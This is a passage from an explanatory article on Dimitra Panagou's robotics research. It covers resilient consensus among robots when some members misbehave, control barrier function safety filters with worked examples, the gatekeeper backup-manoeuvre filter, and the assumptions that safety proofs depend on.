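The two groups must be nonempty and must not overlap. The smallest possible t is the largest r for which the network is r-robust. A solver can rule out many pairs at once, and Panagou reports that the method was more efficient than earlier ones. The method can also give a lower bound on robustness, which is useful because underestimating robustness is safe. Designers can instead choose a network whose robustness follows from its pattern of connections. Usevitch and Panagou proved such results for k-circulant networks, in which the robots form a ring and each connects to the next k.

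Tekriwal and colleagues, including Panagou, checked the consensus theorem with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The theorem covers a fixed network with at most F misbehaving robots in total, each of which sends the same value to all its neighbours. In this setting, W-MSR guarantees consensus if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. For F = 1, this means that in any two separate groups of robots, either every member of one group hears from at least two robots outside that group, or at least two robots across both groups hear from at least two robots outside their own group.

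The result held, but the published proof needed repairs. It only outlined the argument that honest robots stay within the honest range, so Tekriwal and colleagues wrote that argument out in full. They also filled in missing steps and corrected an imprecise use of "for every" and "there exists" in the main theorem. The wording matters because honest robots that all start at 5 stay at 5 in any network, so the "only if" half of the theorem makes sense only as a claim about every possible starting point. According to the DASC Lab, the paper appeared in April 2024 at TACAS, a conference on software verification. It gave the first machine-checked proof of a consensus algorithm whose members approach agreement gradually. The proof covers the mathematics of W-MSR, but not the software on a robot or the leader-follower extensions.

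That theorem assumes a fixed network, but moving robots gain and lose connections. In *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs* (2019), Usevitch and Panagou gave conditions for tracking leaders over changing links, and simulated teams with two and three malicious members. If the links change arbitrarily, some followers may never receive enough honest messages. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) identifies the followers that will still reach the leaders' value. As an alternative, Panagou's lab has since tried using control barrier functions to steer the robots so that their network stays robust.

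## What does her lab work on now, and what does she say about safety?

Much of the DASC Lab's current work concerns safety filters, which are software placed between a robot's planner, which decides where the robot should go, and its motors. The filter lets safe commands through unchanged and alters unsafe ones. The safety guarantee comes from the filter, so it doesn't require proving anything about the planner, which can be a neural network or a human pilot.

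### Changing a command as little as possible

Many of these filters use a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set, like h in the example of the cart and the wall. The filter limits how fast h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, the robot is far from breaking a rule and h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. The edge condition in Panagou's doctoral work constrained the vehicle only at the limit, whereas a CBF slows its approach.

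Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern form of the method, in which the robot's computer repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and the input constraints

The solution is the permitted input u closest to the planner's output, u_plan. If u_plan already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall and its controller sets its speed directly. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres, and let α(h) = h. The robot may approach the wall no faster than α(h), which is 2 metres per second at this distance, so the filter reduces a planned speed of 5 metres per second to 2. A robot that always moves at the limit is 74 centimetres from the wall after one second and 10 centimetres after three, and it never touches the wall.

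### When the brakes cannot keep up

This simple version fails once braking takes time, for the same reason that a rule based on distance alone failed for the cart. If a robot is moving at 3 metres per second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2.25 metres to stop and cannot avoid a wall 2 metres away. The filter requires an immediate drop to 2 metres per second, which the brakes cannot achieve.

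The filter can also fail when the robot still has room to stop. When the robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, it is exactly at its speed limit. To stay within the limit as it gets closer, it would have to brake at 3 metres per second squared. It can't brake that hard, so the optimisation problem has no solution, even though braking at 2 metres per second squared would avoid the wall.

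A gentler α solves this. With α(h) = h/2, the limit at 3 metres is 1.5 metres per second, and staying within it takes braking of only 0.75 metres per second squared. But the robot is also slower everywhere. The choice of α affects both whether the filter works and how much it slows the robot.

Another solution is to build the stopping distance into h, as with the cart. This is easy for a cart but hard for a drone that must avoid several obstacles with limited thrust. In *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, Parwana and Panagou (2023) list finding a valid CBF under these conditions as one of the field's unsolved problems.

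The 2024 survey by Panagou, Garg, Usevitch and others collects her group's answers, including CBFs for robots with limited inputs, tasks with time limits, and systems in which the input changes the speed only gradually. Some of these CBFs also allow for disturbances. For example, if a current can push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.5 metres per second, the robot's own speed 2 metres from the wall must not exceed 1.5 metres per second.

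The survey also covers the time between a computer's updates. A robot that holds a speed of 2 metres per second for a full second travels 2 metres and reaches the wall, even though the command was safe when issued. The filter therefore needs a margin that grows with the time between updates. To reduce unnecessary caution, the group adjusts the parameters of α while the robot is moving. The basic filter finds the best input only for the present moment, so the group also has a form of CBF that accounts for future trajectories.

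### Adjusting to how other robots behave

Caution is especially limiting among robots that do not cooperate, because a robot that assumes the worst of every neighbour keeps far away from all of them. Parwana and Panagou instead let α change with a trust factor.

If α(h) = νh and two robots are 4 metres further apart than the minimum distance, then h = 4. With ν = 0.5, the gap can close at up to 2 metres per second. If the neighbour's behaviour makes the condition easy to satisfy, the robot's trust in it rises. The robot might then raise ν to 0.75, which allows the gap to close at up to 3 metres per second. If the neighbour keeps turning towards it, trust falls and the robot starts to slow down earlier.

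Changing ν does not move the edge of the safe set, because νh is zero at h = 0 for any ν. But a change can leave the robot with several conditions that no single input can satisfy. Parwana and Panagou derived limits on how fast the parameters may change so that at least one input still satisfies every condition. A designer can choose any rule for updating the parameters, even a rule of thumb, and the method adjusts it to respect those limits.

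They tested the method in simulation. A hostile robot could still behave well to gain trust and then swerve. Safety then depends on whether the other robot can still brake and steer enough to meet the condition. Panagou gave her 2023 seminar at Georgia Tech on this subject.

### Always keeping a way out

Her group's other main filter, gatekeeper, does not need a CBF. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, designed it for robots that discover their surroundings as they move. The designer supplies a backup manoeuvre that leads to a place where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. For a quadrotor among fixed obstacles, the manoeuvre can be to stop and hover. The filter then repeats four steps:

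1. It takes the planner's latest path and builds candidates from it. Each candidate follows the path for a certain time and then switches to the backup manoeuvre.
2. It simulates the candidates and checks that each one stays inside the space known to be safe and ends in the backup's safe region.
3. It commits the robot to the valid candidate that follows the planner's path for longest.
4. If no candidate is valid, the robot continues on the last committed path, which already ends in a backup manoeuvre.

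For example, a drone that can see 8 metres ahead, flies at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. That leaves 4 metres, so it can commit to flying for one more second and then braking. Normally, it sees further ahead and commits to a new path before that second is up. If the camera fails, no new candidate path passes the check, so the drone brakes as planned and stops within the space it has already seen.

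The check covers only a few seconds or minutes of motion, but it guarantees safety indefinitely because every committed path ends somewhere the robot can stay safe.

Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter tracing the edge of a wildfire for 50 minutes. It was meant to fly at 15 metres per second and stay 100 metres from the fire. It received a thermal image only every ten seconds, and its only other information was that the fire could spread at no more than 8 kilometres per hour. The backup manoeuvre was to fly directly away from the fire.

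| Method | Closest to the fire | Average distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 m inside it | 98 m | 15.1 m/s |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Earlier backup filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s |

FASTER, an existing planning method, kept the helicopter out of the fire but let the fire surround it. The earlier backup filter blends the planner's command with the backup's, so the helicopter was always partly flying away. With gatekeeper, the helicopter stayed safe and close to both targets. The comparison somewhat favours gatekeeper, since Agrawal and colleagues had to adapt the other two methods, neither of which was designed for a spreading fire.

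They also simulated a quadrotor in 15 obstacle courses. It reached the goal in 13 with gatekeeper and in 10 with a filter based on model predictive control, which plans by solving a larger optimisation problem. But in the five easiest courses gatekeeper was slower, at about 0.6 metres per second against 0.9. They then flew a real quadrotor that mapped its surroundings as it went, and it hit nothing. In some tests gatekeeper filtered a human pilot's commands.

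*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with two other filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre. In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to retreat into a side pocket. One of the other filters, model predictive shielding, checks whether the robot could follow its plan for one more tenth of a second and then retreat. The other, backup CBF, adjusts the command to keep an immediate retreat possible.

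With both of these filters, the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper also considers switching to the backup later, up to ten seconds ahead. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then left the pocket and reached the goal. Gatekeeper left the planner's command unchanged 87.5% of the time, against 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for Backup CBF. These figures come from five trials in a hallway that suits gatekeeper's longer search. The more general result is a proof that gatekeeper accepts the planner's command in every state where model predictive shielding does.

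The main limitation of gatekeeper is that a backup manoeuvre must exist. A vehicle that has to keep moving forwards cannot hover, for instance. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025), Agrawal and Panagou applied the method to such vehicles, which had to avoid several zones whose shape depended on the vehicle's own state. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) extends the method to formations of aircraft over cities.

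Even hovering is safe only while the battery lasts, so Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots*, describe a version in which the backup manoeuvre is a flight to the charging station. Another version spaces out the visits so that several drones can share one station, and the group has flown it with three drones. The same method works for other things that run down over time, such as a camera-guided drone's knowledge of its exact position. The drone can limit its position error by always keeping a familiar landmark within reach.

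### Keeping a moving team connected

CBFs also address a problem left unsolved by the group's work on lying robots. When the robots move apart, the team can lose the r-robustness it needs to filter out false messages. Fixing the links in advance would prevent that, but would force the team to hold a pattern that may not fit through a narrow gap.

Haejoon Lee and Panagou made network robustness the safety rule. The safe set contains every arrangement of the team in which the network is robust enough, regardless of which links make it so, and a robot may therefore break a link if other links make up for it.

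Robustness is hard to use in a CBF because it is a whole number and can drop from 3 to 2 the moment a link breaks. A CBF needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so that the filter can react before the drop. A designer can get one by replacing each yes-or-no link with a weight that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as two robots approach the limit of their radio range. Robustness is also harder to control than the distance between two robots because it depends on the whole team's positions. The group tested its controller on eight small drones, after an earlier field test with seven ground vehicles.

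### Learned components

The lab uses learning in several parts of a robot's software, including the model of how the robot moves. A learned model, such as a Bayesian neural network, gives a range of possible next states, and the range widens as the robot looks further ahead. If each sample state leads to three more at every step, three samples become 177,147 after ten steps. Hardik Parwana and Panagou's method, FORESEE, expands the set of samples at each step, then compresses it to a few that preserve statistics such as the average and the spread. The robot can then predict several steps ahead quickly enough to tune its controller in flight, as the group showed with a quadrotor.

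Learning can also be used to choose α. In a paper for the December 2025 Conference on Decision and Control, Taekyung Kim, Randal Beard and Panagou used it to adapt CBFs for a quadplane, a winged aircraft that takes off vertically. In an earlier paper, Kim, Panagou and another colleague accounted for the uncertainty of the learned predictions when adjusting the parameters, which matters because a network can be badly wrong in situations unlike its training data.

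The planner can use methods from generative AI. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and refine it step by step. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2026) uses the same process to generate a robot's path. Kim did this work as an intern at Toyota. The planner needs no training, because the robot's equations of motion guide the refinement. A shield similar to model predictive shielding acts on every sample during the refinement, so the robot can follow the finished path safely. Filtering only the finished path might waste most of the computation on paths the robot could never use.

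Two more papers from 2026 apply gatekeeper to robots that gather information and to missions with a limited budget. In this work, learning improves the robot's predictions or performance, while a separate check provides the guarantee. The exception is a learned α, where a bad prediction can leave the filter without a solution.

### Her position, and what a proof leaves out

Panagou treats safety as a list of constraints that a robot must satisfy at every moment. The constraints can cover obstacles, energy or the team's network, and the robot's designers should prove that it will satisfy them even with incomplete information about its surroundings. Naveed and colleagues write in their overview that safety must also not compromise the mission too much, which explains why the lab is trying to make its filters less restrictive.

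Panagou's 2024 plenary lecture was about combining control with estimation and learning. Estimation gives the controller the robot's position and the possible error in it, and learning improves the model. In 2025 she was a program co-chair of the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, which Michigan hosted. She told ECE Magazine (2025) that there was value in "bringing together diverse perspectives from control theory, machine learning, and optimization". The lab's overview and its comparison of backup filters do not cover the wider risks or regulation of AI.

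The main objection to her position is that the proof no longer holds if the model is wrong, as it was for the cart with wet brakes, or if the sensing or the safe set is wrong. Her group usually responds by assuming a limit on each error and proving safety for every error within that limit.

For the model, gatekeeper keeps the robot a distance R away from anything unsafe, where R is the furthest the robot can stray from its committed path. It keeps the backup region slightly further away. Without that extra distance, every new path could be too close to an obstacle once the robot had drifted a little, and the robot would remain stuck in its backup manoeuvre.

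In the quadrotor flights, Agrawal and colleagues measured the drone straying by 5 to 10 centimetres, so they set R to 10 centimetres. They also checked paths with a simplified model of the drone, because a more accurate one caused delays on the onboard computers. The guarantee for those flights therefore depends partly on measurements. A gust stronger than any during the measurements could push the drone further than R.

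To handle imperfect sensing, the group's CBF controllers allow for the largest possible error in the estimated state. If the robot near the wall estimates its distance at 2 metres and could be wrong by 30 centimetres, it has to behave as if the distance were 1.7 metres. Some errors have no firm upper limit, so for a formation of drones around a walking person, the group enlarged the safety distances according to the estimated error and claimed safety only with high probability.

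The safe set is the hardest of the three to get right. Gatekeeper treats space that the camera has not seen as occupied, but the proof assumes that whatever the robot perceives as safe really is safe. A depth camera that misses a pane of glass breaks that assumption. In the wildfire simulation, the corresponding assumption is the fire's maximum speed. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the assumed maximum to 16 kilometres per hour, the helicopter flew 37% further from the fire on average and 19% slower. Those changes are modest for so large a safety margin, but the method still depends on knowing how fast a fire can spread.
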